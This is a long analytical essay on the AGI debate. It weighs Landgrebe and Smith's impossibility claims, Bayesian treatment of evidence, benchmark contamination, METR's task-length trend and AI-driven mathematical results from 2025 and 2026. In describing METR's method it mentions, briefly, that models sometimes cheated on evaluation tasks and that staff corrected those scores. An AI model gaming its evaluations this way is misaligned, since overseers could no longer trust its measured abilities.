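Landgrebe and Smith say that the gamble is too simple to generalise from because real complex systems lack its regularity. They are right that human affairs contain no fixed multipliers, but people's lives are still full of recurring patterns, such as grammar, seasons and the way objects fall. Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models mostly get syntax right. So the disagreement is about how much of intelligence depends on patterns that a machine could learn, and the definition of ergodicity cannot settle that.

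### What neural networks can represent

Defenders of machine learning sometimes reply with the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in versions published in 1989. It concerns a simple neural network of the form

g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)

The network multiplies its inputs x by a table of numbers, A, and adds more numbers, b. It passes each result through a fixed curve, σ, and combines the outputs using another table, C. The theorem is that if σ is continuous and not a polynomial, such a network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired on a closed and bounded range of inputs, though it may need to be very large. One way to picture this is to use σ to make steep steps, then add a step up and a step down to make a narrow bar. Enough bars of different heights can approximate any smooth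 curve.

If intelligent behaviour is a function that turns what someone perceives into what they do, some network could therefore represent it very closely. Landgrebe and Smith accept that networks are not limited by their capacity to represent the function, but they point out that the theorem proves only that suitable numbers for A, b and C exist, not that training on a finite amount of data will find them. They add that the theorem assumes a bounded range of inputs and a fixed function, whereas natural systems are open and keep changing.

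People on the other side of the debate agree with the point about training. Guerzhoy classifies well-known arguments against language models and finds that a surprising number are about whether the models can learn an ability from a feasible amount of data, even when they seem to be about what the models could ever represent. One example is Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack a world model, an internal picture of how the world works. A big enough network could contain one, so the question is whether it can learn one from text alone.

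The other limits are less serious. A camera or a microphone can deliver only a bounded range of signals, so a machine's inputs at any moment are bounded even if the world isn't. A fixed function can also handle a changing situation if its inputs include the relevant context. The right answer to "What time is it?" changes every minute, but the rule "look at the clock and read it out" stays the same. This helps only if the machine can handle contexts it has never met, which again depends on what it has learned.

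### From "no guarantee" to "impossible"

Even if distribution shift is unavoidable, Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion does not follow from their premises. *Why machines will still not rule the world* shows that good results in training don't guarantee good results later, and concludes from this that no machine will ever achieve AGI. But the lack of a guarantee only means that nobody has proved the machine will succeed. Many medical students who train in London become good doctors in Nairobi without any mathematical guarantee that they will.

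Whether a system succeeds after a shift depends on what has changed and what the system has learned. Two programs could both score perfectly in training on sums up to 1,000, but if one memorised a table of answers and the other learned the rule for carrying digits, only the second will still be right for larger numbers. Statistical learning theory does not predict which of the two a given training run will produce, so someone has to test the result.

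People face the same uncertainty. Evolution shaped the human brain in environments without traffic, algebra or telephones. Nothing guaranteed that such a brain would cope with a modern city, yet it does, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge in their definition of intelligence.

They would answer that brains differ from computers because a computer runs algorithms, algorithms implement mathematical models, and nobody can build an adequate model of a complex system. But "model" has more than one meaning here. A learning program is mathematical in the sense that its steps are calculations, but that doesn't mean it must contain equations that forecast the people and objects around it. A person can catch a ball without calculating its flight, by moving so that the ball stays at a steady angle in view, and a robot could follow the same rule.

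To prove "impossible" rather than just "no guarantee", Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that no program could have whatever lets brains cope. Their objections to simulating the brain show at most that nobody could obtain the equations needed to do it.

### Do machines need perfect models?

Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith's main mistake is to demand an adequate model. He argues that by "adequate" they seem to mean perfect, and no thinker has a perfect model of anything. He quotes the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that every model has to ignore some details, because one that included everything would overwhelm its user and make action impossible. Animals' senses similarly filter out most of what surrounds them. If this is right, an incomplete model may be necessary for intelligence as well as a limitation on it.

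Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can build a mathematical model that predicts what will happen as two people talk. Rapaport asks why a speaker would need such a prediction. People can't predict their conversations either, and they manage by responding to each remark as it comes and clearing up misunderstandings when they notice them.

Rapaport also doubts that mathematicians have found every way to model complex systems. Landgrebe and Smith say that a suitable method would require a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled it out. Rapaport objects that this is an appeal to authority, and that nobody could have foreseen calculus either. He adds that Landgrebe and Smith rely on a textbook that describes complex systems as algorithmic and rejects the idea that they are incomprehensible.

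Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, even though a rocket might get there.

He agrees that neural networks trained on statistics probably won't be enough by themselves, and he expects AGI to need other components, such as explicit reasoning and common-sense knowledge. He also doesn't show that an imperfect model would be good enough. That depends on which details the machine misses and how often they matter.

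### What Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail at

Their thesis has testable consequences. Some come from their 2023 book, which Rapaport quotes at length, and others from *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

| Machines will not be able to | Reason given | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reply appropriately throughout any conversation | Nobody can collect enough training data | Long conversations on open-ended topics, at the level of ordinary people |
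| Respond reliably to urgent cries for help, or understand puns | Their models of language are inadequate | Failures no more common than among people |
| Match people's social and ethical abilities | Nobody can engineer these abilities | Sound handling of unfamiliar social situations over long periods |
| Cope with sequences of symbols absent from their training data | They have learned only a fixed distribution | Success on new kinds of problem written after training ended |
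| Stay reliable as conditions keep changing | Learning gives no guarantee under distribution shift | Steady performance over months in a changing environment |
| Acquire practical intelligence, which works below the level of consciousness | No suitable training data could ever exist | Robots that pick up everyday physical skills and adapt them |

The prediction about conversation matters most because Landgrebe and Smith, in their book, call mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI. By their own standard, a machine that mastered language would refute their whole thesis. Rapaport suggested in 2024 that ChatGPT arguably already replied appropriately in conversation, though he thought it did not understand what it was saying.

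In their prediction about new sequences, Landgrebe and Smith must mean new kinds of problem. Taken literally, the prediction is too easy to refute, because almost any long sentence is a sequence that nobody has written before, and language models handle new sentences all the time. People can still argue about how different a problem has to be to count as new.

They also hold two conflicting expectations about testing. They predict that tests with continually renewed problems, built to resist tuning by developers, will show that machines are not intelligent. But they are also confident that developers will learn to optimise for any test of reliability under changing conditions. If so, the tests they expect to prove them right cannot exist, and they could dismiss any success as the result of tuning. Their predictions can be tested fairly only if both sides agree beforehand which results would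 count.

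## Is there "no evidence", or does step-by-step progress count?

Someone can reject every impossibility argument and still say there is no evidence that AGI is coming, as one commenter did on the Effective Altruism Forum. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher's post, argued that a reasonable person should give at least a 1 per cent chance to superintelligence, meaning AI far above the human level, within five years. The commenter replied that the chance for any single decade starts well below 1 per cent, and that there is "little to no evidence" that AGI or superintelligence is possible soon. The commenter knew about recent progress but thought it did not count, because language models cannot work out which abilities they lack and then learn them efficiently.

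Another participant thought the same progress made AGI within ten years a realistic possibility, but saw little point in listing examples because the sceptic probably knew them already. The two disagreed more about which facts counted as evidence than about the facts themselves.

### Four meanings of "no evidence"

People sometimes say "no evidence" when they mean "no proof". There is no proof that AGI on silicon is possible, but there is also no proof that a half-built bridge will open, and people still make plans that assume it will.

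"No evidence" can also mean that nobody has produced a finished example. Whether this is true of AGI depends on the standard, and it matters less than it seems. In 1902 nobody had flown a powered aeroplane, but the Wright brothers had a glider they could steer. An engineer who watched it fly had good evidence that a powered aeroplane was possible.

A much stronger claim is that nothing anyone has observed makes AGI more probable. Anyone who defends it has to argue that every result so far was just as likely if AGI is out of reach. The commenter seems to have meant roughly this, since they complained that current progress leads somewhere other than AGI.

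Finally, people say "no evidence for" when they mean "evidence against". A doctor who says there is no evidence that a drug works may mean that nobody has tested it, or that three large trials found no benefit.

### When does absence of evidence count?

Failing to find something is evidence that it isn't there if the search would probably have found it. Suppose a piece of evidence would turn up with probability p if a claim is true and with probability q if it is false. If the evidence doesn't turn up, the odds of the claim are multiplied by

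(1 − p) / (1 − q)

Someone who opens a fridge will see the milk 95 per cent of the time if there is any, and never if there is none. Not seeing it multiplies the odds that there is milk by 0.05, so there is probably none. But someone who glances into a barn for a lost needle might spot it one time in a thousand if it is there. Not seeing it multiplies the odds that it is there by 0.999, which barely changes them.

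The absence of AGI in 1970 was weak evidence that it was impossible. The fastest computers of the time did fewer than 10^8 operations a second, less than a ten-millionth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, so even someone certain that AGI was possible would not have expected to see it. Slow hardware explains the absence of AGI less well as chips improve. Suppose a forecaster thinks that if today's methods can reach AGI at all, there is an even chance they will by 2035. If 2035 comes without AGI, the forecaster should halve the odds that today's methods can reach it. The odds that some other method can reach it in silicon should fall much less.

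*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a sceptical essay from November 2025, asks why language models had written trillions of words without producing one correct new idea in any scientific or academic field. If the models could generalise well, after reading more than any person ever has, such an idea should probably have appeared. That was a reasonable argument at the time, but AI systems have since proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Anyone who lowered their estimate because no such idea had appeared should now raise it again.

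The essay also offers positive evidence against AGI by present methods. DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the top league of the computer game StarCraft II by copying human games and then playing against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even if a human professional needs 23 years of practice, a deliberate overestimate, the human still learns more than 2,500 times faster. Slow learning matters far more where examples are scarce, as with psychotherapy sessions, which almost nobody records, or where opponents keep changing their tactics, than in a computer game, where a machine can practise easily. So AlphaStar's slowness is some evidence that its kind of training won't lead to AGI. It is hardly evidence against AGI in silicon, because it concerns how one program learned, not what a chip can run.

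### Climbing trees to reach the moon

An older objection is that AI keeps improving but the improvements don't lead towards general intelligence. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel complained in the 1960s that people who saw a computer take a first step assumed the remaining steps would be of the same kind. Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. It became famous through a comparison he credited to his brother Stuart, that it was like claiming the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took up the objection in her 2021 paper "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think", which lists four fallacies in AI research. The first is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a single continuum.

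The forum commenter made a similar argument, comparing science to a ladder on which having climbed many steps does not mean that few remain. The example was Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a Victorian design for a mechanical computer. Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of its powers in 1843, and another century passed before anyone built ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer. That delay is a good reason to distrust confidently predicted dates. But Babbage's design was a step towards the modern computer, so it is a poor example of a step that led nowhere.

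The objection is right that progress isn't always evidence, and likelihood ratios show why. Monkeys would climb trees just as well whether or not they were ever going to reach the moon, so the ratio is 1 and their climbing is no evidence that they will. Rockets flying higher and higher were evidence, because that was more likely if rockets could reach the moon than if some obstacle would stop them on the way. Similarly, an AI result is evidence to the extent that it is more likely if human-level intelligence in silicon is possible than if it isn't.

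Suppose someone gives odds of 1 to 9, a 10 per cent chance, that machine learning can lead to AGI. (Where such starting odds should come from is a separate question.) Then a result appears that is four times as likely if the claim is true:

1/9 × 4 = 4/9

Odds of 4 to 9 are a probability of 4/13, or about 31 per cent. A sceptic could still think the claim is probably false, but would have to accept that there is some evidence for it. Someone who thought the result only 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would end up at about 12 per cent. Seeing a monkey in a tree would leave the probability at 10 per cent.

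### Are ten benchmarks ten pieces of evidence?

If one good benchmark result multiplies the odds by 4, multiplying by 4 for each of ten results would raise them by a factor of 4^10, which is more than a million. Starting odds of 1 to 9 would become more than 100,000 to 1. Nobody should become that confident because a model did well on ten tests.

The mistake is to treat the results as independent. A model that does well on one mathematics test will probably do well on the next, whatever its prospects of becoming AGI. Suppose that after the first good result, each of the other nine has a 95 per cent chance of being good if the claim is true and a 90 per cent chance if it is false. The combined ratio is then

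4 × (0.95/0.90)⁹ ≈ 6.5

and the probability rises to about 42 per cent. The nine extra tests together add less than the first one did.

Benchmark scores tend to move together. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a general factor. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported strong evidence of a general factor in 591 language models that had taken 12 tests. A year earlier, Ryan Burnell and colleagues had studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. The writer and investor Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a rise of about five points on that score has gone with a doubling in the length of task that a model can usually complete.

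Ten high scores that share a common factor are weaker evidence than ten independent results, because the tests partly measure the same thing. But the factor is itself evidence that one way of building models improves many skills at once. The strength of that evidence depends on what the factor consists of. Larger models trained on more data may be better at everything, including remembering what they have read, and Ilić and Gignac asked in their title whether they had found intelligence or only achievement. The factor is also not evidence about skills that none of the tests measured.

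Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, distinguishes performance on a test from the capability behind it. If a system solves 80 per cent of a set of mazes, it may be very good or the mazes may have been easy. Knowing the largest maze it can reliably solve is more useful, because that predicts how it will do on a new one. A test that measures a capability well in people may also fail for other kinds of test-taker. A dog would score zero on a written intelligence test, though dogs have some intelligence. With AI, a test can easily overstate capability instead. A person who passes a law exam usually has the everyday abilities a lawyer needs, but a machine might pass without them.

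### Which results would tell the two views apart?

Machine learning might be building general ability, or it might be building a growing collection of separate skills. Either way, scores should rise on the tests developers train for, so those scores do little to show which view is right. The two views should lead to different predictions about tests developers don't train for.

| Where to look | If training builds general ability | If it builds separate skills |
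|---|---|---|
| New kinds of task, written after training ended | Scores drop a little | Scores collapse |
| Skills that developers did not aim at | They improve along with the rest | They stay about where they were |
| Trends over several years | They hold as the tasks get harder | They flatten once tasks move away from the training data |

Real results will usually fall between these columns, and both people could be partly right. A method might build abilities that transfer widely within programming and mathematics but not to running a business.

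### Leaked answers and flawed tests

Tests of transfer are useful only if the model wasn't trained on the answers. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in training data, is hard to avoid when developers train on much of the public internet.

SWE-bench, a prominent example, consists of 2,294 problems that programmers reported in real open-source software. A model succeeds if its repair passes the project's own tests. Developers commonly quoted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked, and the best systems reached about 80 per cent. *Why machines will still not rule the world* recounts that OpenAI stopped reporting those scores in February 2026. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests rejected repairs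 that worked. The audit also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

Leaked solutions make a model look better than it is, while tests that reject correct work make it look worse. The 59.4 per cent applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI had picked because a model kept failing them. That is 82 flawed problems, about 16 per cent of the 500, though the rest may have flaws too.

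A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, is better protected against contamination. Leading models scored about 23 per cent when it came out, compared with more than 70 per cent for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems are also longer and harder, so leaked answers may not explain the whole difference.

Researchers hid one of the wrong options in some multiple-choice questions and asked models to guess it. Some commercial models could, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the test. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects such contamination in all settings. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some developers privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result, which is likely to be partly luck because the scores are noisy. Landgrebe and Smith see all this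 as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

When a test has leaked, a model without the skill is almost as likely to get a high score as a model with it. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so anyone who had counted the score as evidence should return to their earlier estimate, but not go below it. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, although they think AGI is impossible. They write that treating the failure of benchmarks as support for their thesis would be a mistake, because a bad test of an ability cannot show that the ability is absent. They also concede that models still make measurable, if more modest, progress on tests that resist contamination, which is the progress a sceptic needs to explain.

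### Measuring AI by the length of the task

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known long-run trend. It expresses the difficulty of a task as the time that a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the measurement works as follows:

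1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically.
2. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on estimates.
3. It gives the model a harness, the software that lets it use tools and carry out actions, and runs it six times on each task.
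4. Staff look for runs in which the model cheated and correct the scores.
5. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and h is two hours, the model has an 80 per cent chance on a half-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on an eight-hour one.

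A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, and the model is usually several times faster. The model's chance of success also varies from task to task, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the figures up to early 2026. The last row of the table comes from Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, and uses a newer set of tasks.

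| Model | Year | Tasks it completes half the time take a person about |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | late 2026 | A working week |

The recent figures are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and failed too rarely for METR to locate its limit. In January 2026 METR (2026) had enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged collection as nearly saturated. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

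*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) introduced much longer tasks. Faisal reports that the horizon on these tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. However, most of the human times are now estimates, because few people want to spend several weeks on a timed test task.

### What the trend leaves out

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar when reliability has been the main weakness of these systems (Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*). Horizons at 80 per cent are much shorter, but METR replies that they have grown at a similar rate, so the choice of success rate affects the length of the horizon more than its growth. METR has not measured the 99 per cent horizon, which would take many more tasks, and people who let a machine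 work unsupervised may need that figure most.

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also object to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people (Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*). One of METR's tasks, writing software to match payments across time zones and currencies, took experts nearly 24 hours. Yet in 2025, models that could do long programming tasks still made mistakes with the letters in "strawberry". The time a task takes is a fair guide to how hard it is for people, but it may not show how hard it is for a machine. The horizon is therefore an average over the tasks that METR happened to choose.

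*How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version of the plot had only 14 tasks in the range that decided the leading models' scores, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's time horizon. Most of those tasks were in cybersecurity and machine learning, which the developers were already training for. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin adds that the human sample was small and biased, and that the tasks are unlike real jobs. They rarely have penalties for mistakes or limits on resources, and they never involve working with anyone else.

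METR acknowledges much of this. It found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers areas beyond programming, such as self-driving and operating a computer. Horizons there also grew exponentially, but from very different levels. This is some evidence that the trend doesn't come only from training on METR's kind of task.

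Companies have begun to publish figures on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. Their 50 per cent horizon on this work was therefore perhaps two or three hours, far short of a working week. Results ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing some kinds of code. Naam calculates that at 80 per cent reliability, the horizon on real work is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extending METR's trend gives estimates 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

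Part of that gap arises because METR's testers are new to each task. An expert who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster, which could explain a tenfold difference and leave a factor of three or four unexplained. The OpenAI figures still show rapid improvement, since the success rate doubled in seven months, but METR's horizon is a very poor guide to the length of job that a company can hand over.

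The trend is strong evidence against the sceptical view that machine learning would stall at short and simple tasks. Task length has risen from 30 seconds to a 40-hour week, a factor of 4,800, and the curve has not yet flattened. It is much weaker evidence against the view that these methods work only on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning, in which a system practises and gets a reward for success, is easiest to use on those tasks, so someone who holds this view would also expect METR's original curve to keep rising.

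METR's November report tried to test this by including tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR's own researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the evaluations useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, according to Faisal, every model had been "clearly below the bar" on the design task a year earlier, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was now "borderline above" it. There are too few such tasks to draw a trend line, so nobody can yet tell whether judgement is following the same curve a few years behind or a slower one.

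## What do the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show?

An open problem in mathematics is an unusually good test of whether a machine can go beyond its training data. The solution can't be in that data because nobody has found it yet, and a computer can check a proof without relying on anyone's judgement. During 2026, AI systems solved many such problems but kept failing at some tasks that most people find easy. This is why people who agree about the results still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

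### Open problems in mathematics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Koellner had used this 1859 conjecture as an example of something nobody knew. It concerns where a particular function equals zero, which determines how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* explains that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Within a day, members of the Lean community had confirmed that the proof was valid and that the statement it proved was the Riemann hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

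*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simpler setting, and he steered the project toward a setting where they might work again. Claude then "far outpaced" him. The proof is therefore excellent evidence that a machine can supply ideas beyond an expert's reach, but not evidence that it would have chosen the same approach on its own.

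OpenAI's results from the previous month are better evidence about machines working alone. On 6 October the company released solutions to 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics, all produced by one unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63 per cent were full solutions and another 27 per cent solved special cases. Each took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, and they very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. *New Math from OpenAI*, by thezvi, notes that in most cases the model worked from a single prompt. The prompt told it to produce a full solution even if the problem was "open".

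The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it produced no publishable result on roughly nine in ten. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not released data on which problems the model failed to solve. The pattern of failures would reveal a lot about the limits of the method. By 10 October the company had also withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Still, no human mathematician has ever solved one in eleven of the open problems in a list that long.

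One of the October proofs settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns approximate answers to hard problems. Suppose someone wants to divide the members of a social network into two groups so that as many friendships as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, meaning that no fast method exists unless P equals NP, but a fast method can always get at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing slightly more is also NP-hard. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considered a construction in the proof completely new. That counts against the view that language models can only rearrange what they have read, unless "rearranging" also covers what human mathematicians do.

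Later in October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the company published a version of the proof in Lean. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room someone needs to turn a needle in every direction. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

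People can pick striking examples from any field, so a count is useful. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 through 2025, when no year had more than four. The ranking measures fame rather than difficulty, but researchers chose which problems to discuss long before anyone could have known which ones would suit AI.

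Counterexamples, single cases that show a general claim to be false, made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues find a share of 21 per cent in the October release. These figures don't support the suspicion that the machines are mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a computer can search for without understanding much.

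It is much less clear how far the ability extends beyond mathematics. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. In physics the results are mixed. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That is a weak example, since no physicist has found one either. But physics, unlike mathematics, eventually requires experiments, which no proof checker can replace.

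### Learning a game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to give a player as little as possible to go on, whereas in mathematics a model has an enormous literature to learn from. The games are abstract and turn-based, and the player has to find out by acting what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that people can solve all the games. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so the number of actions matters as well as the result. A player who presses every button in every position may finish a level without learning much.

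GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness and 99.9 per cent in another, the Provider Adapter. In the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, so it could refer back to its reasons for earlier moves, and condensed the conversation when it grew long.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only (standard harness) | Reasoning kept (Provider Adapter) |
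|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra needed as much reasoning as possible when it had only its notes, but with a fuller record of its earlier play, it did almost as well at the lowest reasoning setting as at the highest. It seems to have been limited by memory rather than thinking time. The best standard run also cost more, about $26,000 compared with $19,000 with the fuller record, presumably because the model had to keep repeating earlier reasoning.

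The 99.9 per cent figure looks fairer for a comparison with people. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and the Provider Adapter lets a model do the same without telling it anything about the games. ARC Prize also has a reasonable case for the standard harness, because the harness treats every company's models alike and the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with notes.

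Software changes have also raised the scores of models other than Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that retaining reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The chipmaker NVIDIA raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent by building it into a larger agent system. A low score can therefore result from the software around a model, so it was premature to read the early ARC-AGI-3 results as a limit on the models themselves. But when the surrounding system is as elaborate as NVIDIA's, it is also hard to tell how much of a high score is due to the model.

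The efficiency results may be more informative than the scores. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and taken the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With its reasoning kept, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. Astra also invented a shorthand for its notes. One entry recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing.

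This is roughly the result to expect if training builds general ability, since the games reward learning rather than recall. The games are a less clean test than an open conjecture, because some of them are public and developers can train on similar ones. ARC Prize declines to call Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

### Easy questions, lasting memory and physical tasks

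In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on a deliberately easy benchmark of 544 elementary questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so that the researchers could see whether a model that gets one right also gets the other three right.

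The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86 per cent. Some weaker models fell much further, with a gap of up to 80 percentage points between the share of families they solved at least once and the share they solved reliably.

Small error rates matter because work has many steps. If a system gets each step right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four steps in a row right with probability

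0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89

and twenty in a row with probability

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

so a job with twenty easy steps would go wrong almost half the time unless something caught the mistakes.

The exam was deliberately made hard for models. Each family of questions was built from one that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the scores are poor evidence of how often models fail at easy questions in general. The researchers also chose tasks that most people can complete, which is a lower standard than tasks people never get wrong. But the failures aren't just random, and today's models seem to be worse at visual perception than at reasoning. Perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than with text.

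Learning on the job is another weakness. A model's network generally stays fixed while people use it, so anything it learns at work has to be kept in notes or a long conversation. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 shows that keeping a good record can do much to make up for this over the length of a game, though its score dropped 37 points in the standard harness, which shows how much depends on the record. Neither result shows a system getting better at a job over a year, as a new employee does.

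Physical tasks are mostly missing from the evidence. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should be able to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Astra's published results cover areas such as programming, browsing and professional work, all of which it can do through a computer. The gap matters by Landgrebe and Smith's standard, which requires practical intelligence, and probably by the OpenAI Charter's, depending on how much manual labour counts as economically valuable work. It matters much less for a test of what a well-educated adult can do at a desk.

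### The argument that AGI is already here

The best-known academic argument that human-level AI has arrived came before most of these results. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment published in *Nature* in February, starts from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Its four authors, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, then remove some requirements that they think people add without noticing. They argue that a general intelligence need not be perfect or know everything, since no person meets either standard. It also need not work like a brain or surpass people.

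Their argument is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence, as a doctor settles on the illness that explains all the symptoms. People never look inside one another's heads to check for understanding. They infer it from conversation and problem-solving, and Chen and colleagues think the same evidence should count for machines. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers into which they sort it:

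- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results at international olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They judged that the leading models had reached the first two tiers. They did not require the third, because hardly any human reaches it.

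They also accuse critics of a "dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism" when those critics predict that machines will fail at some task, see them succeed and then name a slightly harder task. They argue that responding this way does not test a theory.

Most of the essay answers objections one at a time. Language models make things up, but the essay points out that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. Models need far more examples than children do, but the essay argues that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain strength plays as well as one who took a year. Models don't set their own goals or have bodies, but the essay argues that intelligence requires neither, since the Oracle of Delphi answered only when asked and Stephen Hawking's disability did not make him less intelligent.

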